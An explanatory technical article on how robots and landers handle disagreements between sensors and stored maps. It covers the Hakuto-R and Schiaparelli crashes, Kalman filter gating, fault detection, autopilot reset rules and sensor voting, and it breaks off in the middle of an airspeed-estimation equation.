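# How robots handle conflicts between what they sense and what their maps say

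## What does it mean for a robot's senses to contradict its map?

A mobile robot uses two kinds of information about its surroundings. Its sensors, such as cameras, laser scanners and radar, measure what is there now, with some error. Its prior map, a description stored earlier, includes places the sensors cannot reach, such as the room behind a wall or the lane beyond a bend. Software uses the map and the robot's recent motion to predict what each sensor should read next. Usually the prediction and the measurement agree to within their errors, and the software blends them. A conflict is a disagreement too large for their stated uncertainties to explain. It means that either the measurement or the prediction is wrong, but it does not show which.

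### Two lost landers

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, the lunar lander Hakuto-R Mission 1, operated by the Japanese company ispace, began its descent from about 100 km. Its software estimated altitude using an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, while a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. SpaceNews reported that the two figures had converged until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude jumped by the same amount. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software classed the jump as an abnormal sensor value and ignored the altitude measurements from then on. Its estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending at less than 1 m/s, the right speed for touchdown, until its fuel ran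 out. It then fell and struck the Moon at more than 100 m/s.

The rangefinder had been right. Discarding a correct reading because it disagrees with the prior is a false rejection. The rule behind it had a sensible purpose, which ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, described as "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". Rangefinders do fail. The company's next lander hit the Moon hard in June 2025, and ispace (2025) traced that loss to rangefinder hardware that delivered valid measurements too late for the craft to brake. (A filter against wild readings would not have helped there, since the trouble was delay.)

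The rule was dangerous in 2023 because the company had changed the destination. The original site was a plain with few craters. The company moved it after the critical design review of February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. A sudden 3 km jump in altitude over a plain almost certainly means the instrument is broken, but a working instrument should measure such a jump when it passes over a crater rim.

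Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its software miscalculated its orientation. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report of the agency's inquiry, describes how the capsule swung so fast when its parachute opened that its rotation exceeded the range of the inertial unit, which raised a saturation flag. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the capsule was turning at the maximum measurable rate. It added up that rate over time and calculated an orientation that was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down. The error remained after the swinging died down, which happened soon afterward.

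Then the radar altimeter came on and measured distances correctly. The software converted each distance along the beam to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the beam's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a range of 4 km became an altitude of nearly 3.9 km below the ground. A consistency check between the radar and the inertial estimate failed for more than 5 seconds. After that the software used the radar data anyway, because its designers had reasoned that landing was impossible without them. Because the calculated altitude was negative, the software released the parachute. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the capsule fell from about 3.7 km.

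A false acceptance occurs when a robot uses a wrong reading because no check stopped it. Here the wrong reading was the orientation, which came from a saturated instrument and which the design treated as perfect. The check tested the radar range, which was not wrong, so the software would have kept using the bad orientation whether the check accepted or rejected the radar. Tolker-Nielsen notes that the capsule had better evidence on board. An altitude cannot be negative, and the radar could hardly have received echoes from the ground if the capsule had been upside down.

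Neither accident supports a general rule, because the rules they suggest conflict. Schiaparelli's software started using a distrusted altimeter again after a few seconds. That time-out might well have restored the correct altitude on Hakuto-R, but on Schiaparelli it was the final step in the failure.

### Maps, positions and stated uncertainty

In both landers, the expectation was a predicted number. Robots on the ground usually have richer priors. A geometric map records where solid things are. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms: a grid whose cells each hold the probability that the cell is occupied, and a list of features, such as landmarks or wall segments, with their coordinates. A semantic map also records what the things are. *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI* (Raychaudhuri and Chang, 2025) distinguishes maps that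 store this explicitly, as labels such as an object's category, from maps that store it implicitly, as features a neural network has learned.

The prior can also be plain text. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave AI agents in a simulated grid world one sentence per cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5): Frozen ice, safe to walk". *MEM* (2026) describes a robot controller that keeps a written summary of its work, with notes like "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet". Any of these priors can contain a stale entry, one that was true when stored and is now false.

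The form of the prior decides what a conflict looks like to the software. With a geometric map it is a subtraction, which Raychaudhuri and Chang write as

e = z − h(x, m)

Here z is the measurement, x is the robot's position and heading, m is the map element in view, and h is the function that predicts the sensor reading at x if m is correct. The residual e is the difference between the measurement and that prediction. A written memory can't be subtracted from a measurement, so the robot needs another way to judge whether, for example, a picture of a hole contradicts the word "safe".

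Localisation means estimating x, the robot's position, usually by matching sensor data to a map. The standard approach is to keep a probability for every possible position instead of a single best guess. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, illustrate this with a robot that starts in a corridor with no information about its position. When it senses a door, the software raises the probability of every place next to a door and lowers the rest, though not to zero, because one noisy reading can't rule them out. When the robot moves a metre, the whole distribution shifts with it and spreads out slightly. A second door sighting then leaves most of the probability at the one place that fits both sightings.

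When the distribution has a single peak, engineers usually summarise it by its centre and its covariance matrix. The matrix's diagonal entries are the variances, the average squared errors in each direction, which measure how uncertain the estimate is. The off-diagonal entries show whether errors in different directions tend to occur together, as when a robot whose wheels slip more on long moves also drifts further sideways.

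Whether a gap between prediction and measurement counts as a conflict depends on the uncertainty in each. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot rolls half a metre down a hallway. Wheel slip gives the move a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the range sensor has a standard deviation of 0.05 m. If the starting point is exact, prediction and measurement should typically differ by about 0.11 m, the square root of 0.1² + 0.05². A gap of 0.1 m is therefore ordinary, but a gap of 1 m is about nine times the typical difference. A navigation filter would reject that measurement because the gap exceeds a threshold, called a gate, that usually comes from the chi-square distribution.

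All of this depends on the stated uncertainty being accurate. Schiaparelli's design assumed the orientation estimate was correct, so any disagreement had to be attributed to radar error.

### Four explanations of a conflict

An error in any of the residual's three inputs can explain a contradiction. A fourth possible explanation is that an attacker has tampered with those inputs.

- The sensor is faulty, and z is wrong. Mud covers a lens, or a rangefinder degrades in flight.
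- The world has changed, and m is wrong. Someone has closed a door or moved a cupboard. A map that was never right produces the same symptom.
- The robot is lost, and x is wrong. Small errors have built up, or someone has picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere, which roboticists call the kidnapped robot problem.
- Someone is deceiving the robot, with a false signal or an altered map.

Hakuto-R's expected reading was wrong because its map, m, left out the crater rim, while Schiaparelli's was wrong because the capsule had lost track of its own orientation, which is part of x. Both landers were designed on the assumption that a conflict would come from a faulty altimeter.

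The most useful evidence for separating the explanations is probably whether the disagreement follows the sensor or stays in one place. A smear on a lens produces the same phantom obstacle in every corridor. A new wall produces a disagreement at one spot, from every angle and on every visit, while the rest of the map still fits. A lost robot sees mismatches nearly everywhere, but some other position on the map would explain most of them. The software can search for that position if it has kept track of more than one possibility. Repetitive buildings weaken this test because two identical corridors produce the same readings.

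A robot can also check for a faulty sensor by comparing it with others. If a camera detects an obstacle and a laser scanner pointing the same way does not, it becomes more likely that one of the two is faulty and less likely that the world has changed. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) organises such comparisons into what it calls a diagnostic graph. Each edge is a check on the outputs of one or more modules, and the pattern of passed and failed checks indicates which module is at fault. Some checks need only one sensor, such as checking whether a camera-based motion estimator is still tracking enough features in the image.

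A failed check of that kind does not prove that the hardware is broken, because a working camera can also fail in poor visibility. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) therefore models the outcome of each reliability test as depending on both the surroundings and the fault.

People walking past a robot are real, but they are not on its map and will soon be gone. Localisation methods commonly assume a static world, in which the robot's own position is the only thing that systematically affects its readings, and a crowd violates that assumption while it is there. Fox and colleagues faced this problem with museum tour-guide robots, when visitors blocked the sensors for long periods. They updated each robot's estimated position only from readings that objects on the map had very probably produced, which kept the robots localised among crowds.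 A similar rule failed over Atlas crater, which suggests that the rule itself matters less than whether it leaves enough good readings.

Deception is the hardest cause to identify because an attacker can imitate any of the others. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker who knows about the monitor can keep false positions close to normal. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists poisoning the stored map as a possible attack.

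### How much one reading should count

A single sensor reading seldom establishes that the map is wrong, but a robot can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much weight to give it. Suppose a delivery robot's map marks a corridor as open, and experience with the building suggests a 2% chance that something has since blocked it. The robot's sensor reports "blocked" 95% of the time when the corridor is blocked and 1% of the time when it is open. The sensor now reports "blocked".

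Picture 10,000 such trips. On 200 of them there is a blockage, and the sensor reports 190. On the other 9,800 the corridor is open, and the sensor gives 98 false reports. Of the 288 reports, 190 are true, or about 66%. In symbols:

P(blocked | report) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.66

The 66% probability that the corridor is really blocked is lower than most people expect from a sensor with a 1% false alarm rate. Blockages are rare, so the robot passes many open corridors, and even a low rate produces a fair number of false alarms. At 66%, it makes sense for the robot to slow down and look again, because deleting the corridor from the map would be a mistake about one time in three.

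A second, independent "blocked" report raises the probability to about 99.5%, because about 180 of the 190 true cases produce one, while only about one of the 98 false cases does.

The answer depends heavily on the prior probability of a blockage. If that were 20%, a single report would raise it to 96%. If it were one in a thousand, a single report would raise it to about 9%. If it were zero, no number of reports would change it, which is roughly the situation of a design that doesn't allow for the possibility of a 3 km cliff.

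The jump to 99.5% also requires the reports to be conditionally independent, meaning that given the true state of the corridor, one report carries no information about the next. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of the counters on a robot's left and right wheels. Their readings rise together because the robot moved, but given the true distance, an error in one doesn't help predict an error in the other.

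A dirty lens violates this condition. Suppose mud on the lens causes all of the sensor's false reports. Mud that caused one a second ago is still there and will cause another, so in an open corridor the chance of a repeat is close to 100% instead of 1%. A real blockage would produce a repeat about 95% of the time. Since the second report is almost equally likely in either case, it adds little evidence, and the probability of a blockage stays near 66%. If mud causes only half of the false reports and the rest are random, the second report raises that probability to about 78%, still far below 99.5%.

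Likewise, consistent readings after Hakuto-R passed over the crater rim could have ruled out a momentary glitch in its rangefinder, but not a lasting bias.

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, programmed a robot to account for correlations between its observations as it searched buildings for doors and signs. They expected a stationary camera facing a static scene to provide no new information after a few images. Their planner therefore estimated how much readings from nearby viewpoints would repeat one another, and it sent the robot on a detour when the expected information from a new angle justified the extra travel. Detection improved significantly over the alternatives they tested, both in simulation and on a real robot.

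Moving the robot helps when the error comes from the viewing angle or from something in the way, but it helps much less when there is mud on the lens, because the mud moves with the camera. The robot then needs a different kind of sensor, a clean lens, or at least a measure of how dirty the lens is. *SoilingNet* (2019) detects dirt and water on car cameras for this purpose. The car's software can use a severity score to rely less on a dirty camera, and if it knows where the dirt is in the image, it can keep using the clean parts.

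## How does a navigation filter decide that a reading is implausible?

The Kalman filter is the usual algorithm for blending a robot's predictions with its measurements. It stores an estimate of the robot's state, such as its position and velocity, along with a covariance matrix for that estimate, and it repeats two steps. The predict step moves the estimate forward according to the robot's known motion and adds uncertainty:

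x̂ ← F x̂ + B u

P ← F P Fᵀ + Q

Here x̂ is the estimate and P is its covariance. The input u is the motion the robot commanded or sensed, and F and B describe how the state changes over one time step. Q is the uncertainty the motion adds, for example through wheel slip.

The update step corrects the estimate when a reading z arrives:

ν = z − H x̂

S = H P Hᵀ + R

K = P Hᵀ S⁻¹

x̂ ← x̂ + K ν

P ← (I − K H) P

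H converts a state into the reading it should produce, so H x̂ is the predicted reading. The innovation ν is the difference between the actual reading and that prediction. R is the covariance of the sensor's noise, and S is the innovation's expected covariance. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. It is large when the sensor is accurate and the prediction is uncertain.

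After the robot rolls down the hallway, its predicted position has a variance of 0.01 m². Its range sensor has a variance of 0.0025 m², so the gain is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. If the reading differs from the prediction by 0.1 m, the filter moves its position estimate by 0.08 m. The standard deviation of the estimate falls to about 4.5 cm.

If the reading is instead 1 m from the prediction, the gain is still 0.8, so the estimate moves by 0.8 m. The standard deviation is still 4.5 cm, because the formula for the variance P does not include ν, the difference between the reading and the prediction. A plain Kalman filter therefore computes the same uncertainty after an implausible reading as after an ordinary one, so engineers have to add a plausibility check themselves.

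Most robots need an extended Kalman filter (EKF), because readings such as the distance to a wall are not linear functions of position and heading. An EKF predicts the reading with the nonlinear function, but its H is a linear approximation of that function at the current estimate. P does not include the errors this approximation introduces.

### The innovation test

The check uses the innovation. A reading equals H x plus sensor noise v, where x is the true state, so

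ν = H (x − x̂) + v

The innovation therefore contains the error of the estimate and the error of the sensor. If the two are independent, their covariances add, which gives S = H P Hᵀ + R. The test measures the innovation against S:

d² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

In one dimension, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the innovation divided by its standard deviation, then squared. In several dimensions, the inverse of the innovation covariance, S⁻¹, gives less weight to innovations in directions with more uncertainty. If S is diagonal, with variances of 1 m² east-west and 9 m² north-south, a 3 m innovation to the east scores 9 and one to the north scores 1.

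When the model is right, multiplying ν by the inverse square root of S produces independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score d² is the sum of their squares, so it follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the reading has dimensions. The engineer picks the share of good readings to keep and looks up the corresponding gate. In two dimensions, the chance that a good reading scores above t is e^(−t/2), so a gate of 9.21 keeps 99% of them.

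Suppose a drone's predicted position has a variance of 1 m² along each axis and its satellite receiver's readings have a variance of 4 m², so S is 5 m² per axis. An innovation of (3, 4) m scores (9 + 16) / 5 = 5 and passes, as about 8% of good readings would score at least that high. An innovation of (6, 8) m scores 100 / 5 = 20 and fails, as only about one good reading in 22,000 would score at least that high. The gate here is a circle of radius 6.8 m around the predicted position.

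The test compares the reading with what the filter's own model predicts, so it does not need a second sensor. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) calls this analytical redundancy, as opposed to the hardware redundancy of duplicate instruments. It also distinguishes detecting a fault from isolating its source. A gate only detects that there is a fault. The software discards the reading whatever the real cause, because the reading is the one thing it can easily do without.

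How strict should the gate be? At ten readings a second, a 99% gate rejects about six good readings a minute with nothing wrong. That hardly matters if the only consequence is a lost reading, since another arrives a tenth of a second later. It would be intolerable if each rejection made the drone land. A one-dimensional gate at five standard deviations would reject a good reading about once every two days at the same rate, if the noise were Gaussian. But on this drone it would also let through errors of up to 11 m along an axis. (Putting a bound on the errors that get through is the job of protection levels, which need a different calculation.)

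### Faults that stay inside the gate

A slow fault can pass every individual test because the filter's estimate follows it. Suppose the drone's filter tracks position only, and Q adds 0.2 m² between readings, which keeps the predicted variance at 1 m². The gain is then 1/5. If the receiver's position starts to slide by 1 m per reading, the estimate follows, but lags behind. The innovation grows to 5 m, at which point each correction, a fifth of the innovation, matches the 1 m slide. If the slide is in the direction of (3, 4), this innovation is (3, 4) m. Leaving noise aside, every later innovation scores 5 and passes, and the estimate moves another 10 m off course every ten readings.

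Ten such innovations in a row are much less plausible than one. If successive innovations are independent, the sum of their scores follows a chi-square distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, and healthy sequences exceed 31.4 only 5% of the time. These ten sum to 50, and a sum at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 4,500 healthy sequences.

The sum doesn't reflect the directions of the ten innovations, though, which would vary if noise were the cause. A test on their average takes direction into account. Averaging ten independent innovations cuts the variance from 5 to 0.5 m² per axis, so an average of (3, 4) m scores 25 / 0.5 = 50, compared with the original two-dimensional limit of 9.21. The chance of noise alone producing a score at least this high is about one in 70 billion.

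A cumulative test keeps a running total instead of using a fixed window. It adds each new score minus an allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative. Good two-dimensional readings score 2 on average, so with an allowance of 3 the total usually stays near zero. A reading that scores 5 adds 2 to the total, so eight in a row, starting from zero, take it past a limit of 15.

These calculations depend on the innovations, or prediction errors, being independent over time. Willsky (1984) explains in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* that if the model is correct, the innovations form a white sequence, meaning they are uncorrelated across time steps. A persistent pattern is therefore evidence of a fault even when every value is small.

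Engineers worked out much of this for aircraft in the 1970s. Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (NASA report, 1975; *Automatica*, 1976) covers filters designed to be sensitive to particular failures, statistical tests on an ordinary filter's innovations (the differences between actual and predicted readings), and models in which the system jumps between normal and failed states. It also discusses the tradeoff between complexity and performance.

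*A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System* (Bueno, Chow and colleagues, 1975) applied an innovation test to a simplified model of an F-8 jet that tracked pitch rate and angle of attack 32 times a second. Each type of fault leaves a characteristic trace in the innovations, the differences between the readings and the filter's predictions. The engineers could calculate this trace in advance for each type of fault and each possible starting time. Their software compared the traces with a window of recent innovations and raised an alarm if the fit of any trace exceeded a threshold. Thresholds of 5, 9 and 14 gave calculated false-alarm rates of roughly 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

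At the 1% setting, a lasting disturbance to the pitch rate, one-tenth the size of the normal noise, took 36 time steps, or just over a second, to reach a 99% chance of detection. A bias in the angle-of-attack sensor, also one-tenth of that sensor's noise, was calculated to take more than six hours. The filter adapts to such a bias, so its effect on the innovations fades almost as soon as it appears.

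Törnqvist, Gustafsson and Klein (2005), in *GLR Tests for Fault Detection over Sliding Data Windows*, study a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test that looks for faults in a sliding window of data. They credit the original test to Willsky and Jones. Longer windows helped the test detect small lasting faults but not momentary ones, which it either caught within a few steps or missed altogether. In the simulations, false alarms came in bursts because one bad reading could set off several in succession.

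The multiple-model method, which Willsky's 1984 paper describes in detail, compares whole explanations. It runs several Kalman filters side by side. One might assume that everything works, and another that the receiver has acquired a bias. Each filter predicts the next reading, and Bayes' rule updates the probability pᵢ of each assumption:

pᵢ ← pᵢ Lᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ Lⱼ

Lᵢ is the probability density that filter i gave to the reading that arrived. After a long healthy flight, the probability of a failed receiver can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and no later evidence can then raise it. Willsky therefore kept every probability above a floor, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. A filter built on a wrong assumption can also drift so far that it responds slowly when the assumption becomes true. Filters were therefore restarted from the best filter's estimate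 once their probability fell below about 1%.

### When the filter locks out good data

Rejecting a wrong reading does no harm, but if the prediction was wrong, the rejection leaves the error uncorrected. The error can then grow, so that the next good reading differs even more from the prediction, and the filter can go on rejecting a working sensor indefinitely.

The covariance is supposed to keep the filter from rejecting correct readings after its estimate has drifted. Each predict step adds Q to P, so the gate widens while the filter goes without corrections. In the drone example, 100 predictions with no accepted reading raise the position variance from about 1 to 21 m² and widen the 99% gate from 6.8 m to about 15 m. If the estimate had drifted 10 m, which is not unusual after that long, a correct reading would still fall inside the gate. But if the engineer had set Q ten times too small,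 the gate would have widened only to about 8 m, and the filter would reject the correct reading. Engineers call such a filter overconfident because its covariance understates its real errors.

A poor choice of Q is not the only cause. In *An Equivariant Approach to Robust State Estimation for the ArduPilot Autopilot System*, Fornasier, Ge and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle standing still for a long time, using EKF3, the filter in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles. The filter gained information about heading that the measurements did not contain, and its heading estimate was wrong and kept changing. They describe this as a known weakness of EKFs when a vehicle is stationary or moving at constant velocity.

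PX4, another open-source autopilot, uses accelerometer and gyroscope data only in the predict step, so its filter never applies an innovation test to them. A fault in these inertial sensors appears instead as a disagreement with another sensor. PX4's documentation gives the example of strong vibration, which can corrupt the predicted height so badly that the filter rejects a working barometer. One suggested remedy is to double the gate for the main height sensor. The filter can then accept the barometer again, but it also becomes more sensitive to barometer errors.

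The pattern of disagreements can help someone reading the flight log afterwards find the real cause. According to the same documentation, vibration usually disturbs vertical position and velocity as well as horizontal. A wrong heading produces a velocity disagreement that grows quickly once the vehicle starts to move. When satellite positioning is at fault, the receiver's estimate of its accuracy usually gets worse at the same time.

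In a PX4 forum thread called *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a user asked about lock-out. The user wanted to know whether the filter would reject GPS after a ten-second dropout if the estimate had drifted by more than five standard deviations. A reply said that the filter increases its covariance until the gate is wide enough to admit GPS again. PX4's documentation describes a blunter remedy, in which the filter resets its state to the sensor's values.

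### Time-outs and resets in PX4 and ArduPilot

PX4 sets its gates in standard deviations, with a separate setting for each type of measurement. An older version of its code used a gate of five standard deviations for height from the barometer and GPS. PX4 logs the ratio of each innovation to its limit. A ratio above 1 means the reading failed the check, and in normal flight the ratios should stay below 0.5 apart from occasional spikes.

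If a sensor keeps failing, the response depends on what else is available. Take a range finder that measures height above the ground. After 5 seconds of inconsistent data, PX4 resets its height to the range finder's value if that is the active source of height. If other height sources are active, it declares the range finder faulty and continues with the others. (The software on Hakuto-R, by contrast, never went back to its rangefinder.)

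For satellite positioning, the operator chooses between two modes. The default, "automatic", is for a signal that is generally reliable and will probably recover. If the filter has been rejecting satellite positions for too long and has no other source of horizontal position, it resets to them. The "dead-reckoning" mode is for a signal that may be gone for good. In this mode, the filter resets only if it also lacks any source of velocity, such as an airspeed sensor or a camera that tracks the ground.

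If an operator switches on satellite positioning in mid-flight and the data are false, a vehicle in automatic mode resets its position estimate to the false position, which the documentation calls potentially dangerous. Dead-reckoning mode rejects the false data. If the data are correct but the vehicle's own estimate has drifted too far, automatic mode corrects the estimate, while dead-reckoning mode labels the good data faulty. Neither mode can detect a false position at start-up, because the filter has nothing to compare it with, so the operator has to notice the error on the map and correct it by hand.

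ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes similar rules. The filter compares each GPS position and velocity with values predicted from the inertial sensors and ignores those outside the gate. If the disagreement lasts long enough, usually about 7 seconds, the filter resets its position and velocity to the GPS values. In a simulation by Fornasier and colleagues, the jump to the GPS values came after 10 seconds. Another setting limits how large the position uncertainty can become before a reset. A higher limit lets the filter ignore larger GPS glitches but lets compass and inertial errors build up further.

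A separate failsafe measures how far the compass, position and velocity readings differ from the filter's estimates. If any two of these measures stay above a threshold for one second, a vehicle flying in a mode that needs GPS switches by default to landing. In one logged incident, interference corrupted the GPS data, probably because of a nearby radio tower. The vehicle began to land soon after the position and velocity measures had both passed 0.8. The failsafe triggers after one second and the reset after about seven, so a vehicle may already be descending when the reset makes its position estimate jump.

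A post on ArduPilot's forum, *EKF3*, describes a bad reset. The user's vehicle lost GPS and flew steadily on visual odometry, which estimates motion from camera images. When GPS returned, its position was wrong by about 300 m. The user had expected the filter to reject that position, but the estimate jumped to it, and the vehicle lost stability or went into failsafe.

The post does not establish the cause. The user was sending the visual odometry to the autopilot as if it came from a GPS receiver, which may have affected how the filter chose between the sources. An overly wide gate is an unlikely explanation, because a 300 m innovation scores 18,000 with the covariance from the drone example. A reset bypasses the gate, so the filter can adopt a reading no matter how much it disagrees with the current estimate.

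The time-out is still reasonable in the ordinary case, where a small drone has no position source besides the receiver and its inertial sensors. Inertial estimates drift quickly, so after several seconds of disagreement the estimate is more likely to be wrong than the receiver. This is no longer true when the drone has a working visual odometer. An attacker can also get a false signal accepted by keeping it inside the gate or by sustaining it for longer than the time-out.

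### Giving a doubtful reading less weight

Fornasier and colleagues argue that accept-or-reject tests are often insufficient and very sensitive to tuning. A filter can instead use a doubtful reading but limit its effect. ArduPilot, which co-author Andrew Tridgell helps develop, can already do this. If the operator sets the limit on position uncertainty to zero, the filter clips an oversized GPS innovation to the edge of the gate instead of discarding it.

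Fornasier and colleagues instead increase the innovation covariance when the innovation is large:

S′ = β (H P Hᵀ + α ν νᵀ) + R

The factor β is 2 when d² is at least 1. For smaller d², a formula gives β a value that rises from 1 to 2. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the filter resists a large innovation.

To compare these options, suppose the drone's receiver suddenly reports a position 30 m away along one axis. The table shows how far the estimate moves after a single reading, using the same variances as before and replacing S with S′ in the gain.

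| Treatment of a 30 m innovation | Movement of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary update with no gate | 6 m |
| Rejection | 0 |
| Clipping at five standard deviations | 2.2 m |
| Inflated covariance, α = 0 | 5 m |
| Inflated covariance, α = 1 | 1.7 cm |

With α = 1, a single wild reading has almost no effect. If the disagreement persists, P keeps growing because such weak corrections barely reduce it, and the estimate gradually moves to the new position. The filter also responds more slowly to good data. At the same P, an ordinary 2 m innovation moves the estimate by only about 14 cm instead of the usual 40 cm.

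In the simulations, brief GPS glitches disturbed neither this filter nor EKF3. When the GPS position shifted and stayed there, EKF3's estimate jumped to the new position, while the new filter's estimate moved there gradually, at a rate controlled by α. The gradual change is easier on the vehicle's control system, but it does not help determine which source is right, since a false signal that lasts long enough will still move the estimate to the wrong position.

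### Noise that is not Gaussian

The false-alarm rates above assume Gaussian noise, but real sensors often produce more large errors than a Gaussian distribution would. Suppose 95% of a receiver's readings have a standard deviation of 1 m, and the other 5%, from signals that bounced off buildings, have a standard deviation of 5 m. The overall standard deviation is about 1.5 m. If the noise were Gaussian, a gate at three times that would reject 0.27% of good readings, but here it rejects about 1.9%, seven times as many. An engineer who widens the gate to stop the false alarms will miss more real faults.

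*Fault Detection Algorithm for Gaussian Mixture Noises* (2025) addresses this by modelling the noise as a weighted mixture of Gaussian distributions. The innovation then follows a mixture too, to a first-order approximation. If its components have weights pᵢ, means μᵢ and covariances Cᵢ, with an overall mean of μ, the overall covariance is

C = Σᵢ pᵢ [Cᵢ + (μᵢ − μ)(μᵢ − μ)ᵀ]

The test computes (ν − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ν − μ) and compares it with the usual chi-square limit. This value follows a chi-square distribution only approximately, and the approximation is best when the components have similar covariances.

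The evidence comes from one simulated drive. A car with an inertial unit and seven lidars (laser scanners that each measured distances in a single plane) travelled 314 m through a virtual city, matching walls and other flat surfaces to a stored map. The experiment added either a sudden or a steadily growing error to one range measurement. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the new test detected more than 85% of the faulty readings when the sudden error was large. Its detection rate was up to 30% better than that of a test that assumed zero-mean Gaussian noise. In three of the four non-Gaussian noise settings, it detected a growing error 17–23% sooner. It also raised slightly more false alarms. When the components of the mixture had similar means, its advantage almost disappeared.

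The simulation supplied the exact noise mixture and a perfect starting position. A real robot would have to estimate the mixture from its own data, and the gains would probably be smaller.

Willsky reported that the Gaussian formula caused essentially no loss of performance in the multiple-model method, even in applications with decidedly non-Gaussian noise. The two findings are compatible because the multiple-model method compares filters with one another, so an unusually large error tends to count against all of them. A gate compares a single score with a fixed limit, so it depends directly on how often good readings produce large errors.

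## When several sensors disagree, which one should the system believe?

An innovation test compares a reading with the filter's prediction, so it can discard a good reading when the prediction is wrong. A second sensor of the same kind allows a comparison that doesn't involve the prediction. If a drone's two barometers give heights of 100 m and 140 m, at least one is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. Maybeck (1976), in *Failure Detection Through Functional Redundancy*, a report for the US Air Force, gives the usual rule that it takes two signals to reveal a discrepancy and three to find the right value. A system that must survive two failures needs four signals, so that three remain after the first failure.

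### Voting among three

If the sensors give yes-or-no answers, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle", the system can take the majority. Continuous readings almost never match exactly, so engineers often use mid-value selection, which takes the median. Suppose three barometers give altitudes of 100, 102 and 740 m. The mean is 314 m, which is far from all three readings, while the median is 102 m.

If one of three sensors is faulty, the median still falls within the range of the two good readings. When the faulty reading is above or below both good ones, the median is the good reading closer to it. When the faulty reading is between them, it becomes the median but is still within their range. By the same reasoning, the median of 2f + 1 sensors tolerates f faults. The median is a little less precise than the mean when all the sensors are healthy. With Gaussian noise, the median of three healthy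 sensors has a standard deviation about 67% of a single sensor's, compared with 58% for the mean.

A monitor usually runs alongside the vote and excludes any sensor that stays too far from the median for too long. Once only two sensors remain, voting can't determine which is right if they disagree.

### When a faulty unit sends different values to different receivers

In the cases described so far, one computer receives all the readings. Critical systems often have several computers, which need to agree with one another as well as with the sensors.

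Suppose computers A, B and C each have a sensor that detects whether an aircraft has touched down. They exchange readings and take the majority. At the moment of touchdown, A's sensor reads "yes" and B's still reads "no", although both work. C is broken and sends "yes" to A and "no" to B. A counts two votes for "yes" and applies the brakes, while B counts two votes for "no" and doesn't.

A and B could try to catch this by exchanging the answers they received from C. A received "yes" from C, but B reports that C sent "no". Either C sent two different answers or B is faulty and passed on the wrong one. A would receive the same messages in both cases, so it can't determine which unit to ignore.

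A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. If C is faulty, A, B and D exchange what they received from it, so all three have the same three copies and reach the same majority. If B is faulty, A has C's true answer directly and a matching copy from D, which together outvote B's false copy. The computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that agreement despite f such faults takes at least 3f + 1 units, which means four for one fault and seven for two. If every message carries a digital signature that other units can't forge, 2f + 1 units are enough for a majority vote, because two contradictory messages signed by C would prove that C is at fault.

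An attacker could cause such a fault, but it can also happen by accident. For example, two computers that sample a flickering signal a few milliseconds apart can receive different values from the same sensor.

### A physical model as an extra sensor

Triplicate instruments add weight and cost. Maybeck proposed replacing some of them by cross-checking different instruments already on the aircraft. For example, an inertial navigation system measures the roll angle, and a rate gyro in the flight control system measures how fast the aircraft is rolling. Adding up the gyro's rates over time predicts the angle, so the two instruments can check each other. This is another use of analytical redundancy, in which a physical model takes the place of an extra sensor.

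The pattern of failed checks can also help locate the fault. Maybeck used one model to relate the rate gyros to the inertial system and another to relate them to a separate attitude reference. A faulty gyro should make both checks fail, while a fault in the inertial system should make only the first one fail.

The method covered 18 signals from four systems. Maybeck expected it to run about five checks a second and take about a second to remove a failed signal. That was probably too slow for the signals most critical to flight safety, so the method was meant to replace only some of the duplicate hardware.

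Airbus now uses the same idea for airspeed. An airliner normally measures its speed with pitot tubes, which sense the pressure of the oncoming air and can ice up. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a backup speed that its software calculates mainly from the aircraft's weight, its load factor and its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The underlying physics is the equation for lift:

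n W = ½ ρ V² S C(α)

Here W is the weight and n is the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. S is the wing area, ρ is the air density, and C is the lift coefficient, a known function of the angle of attack α. Solving for the speed gives

V = √(2 n W / (ρ S C(α)))

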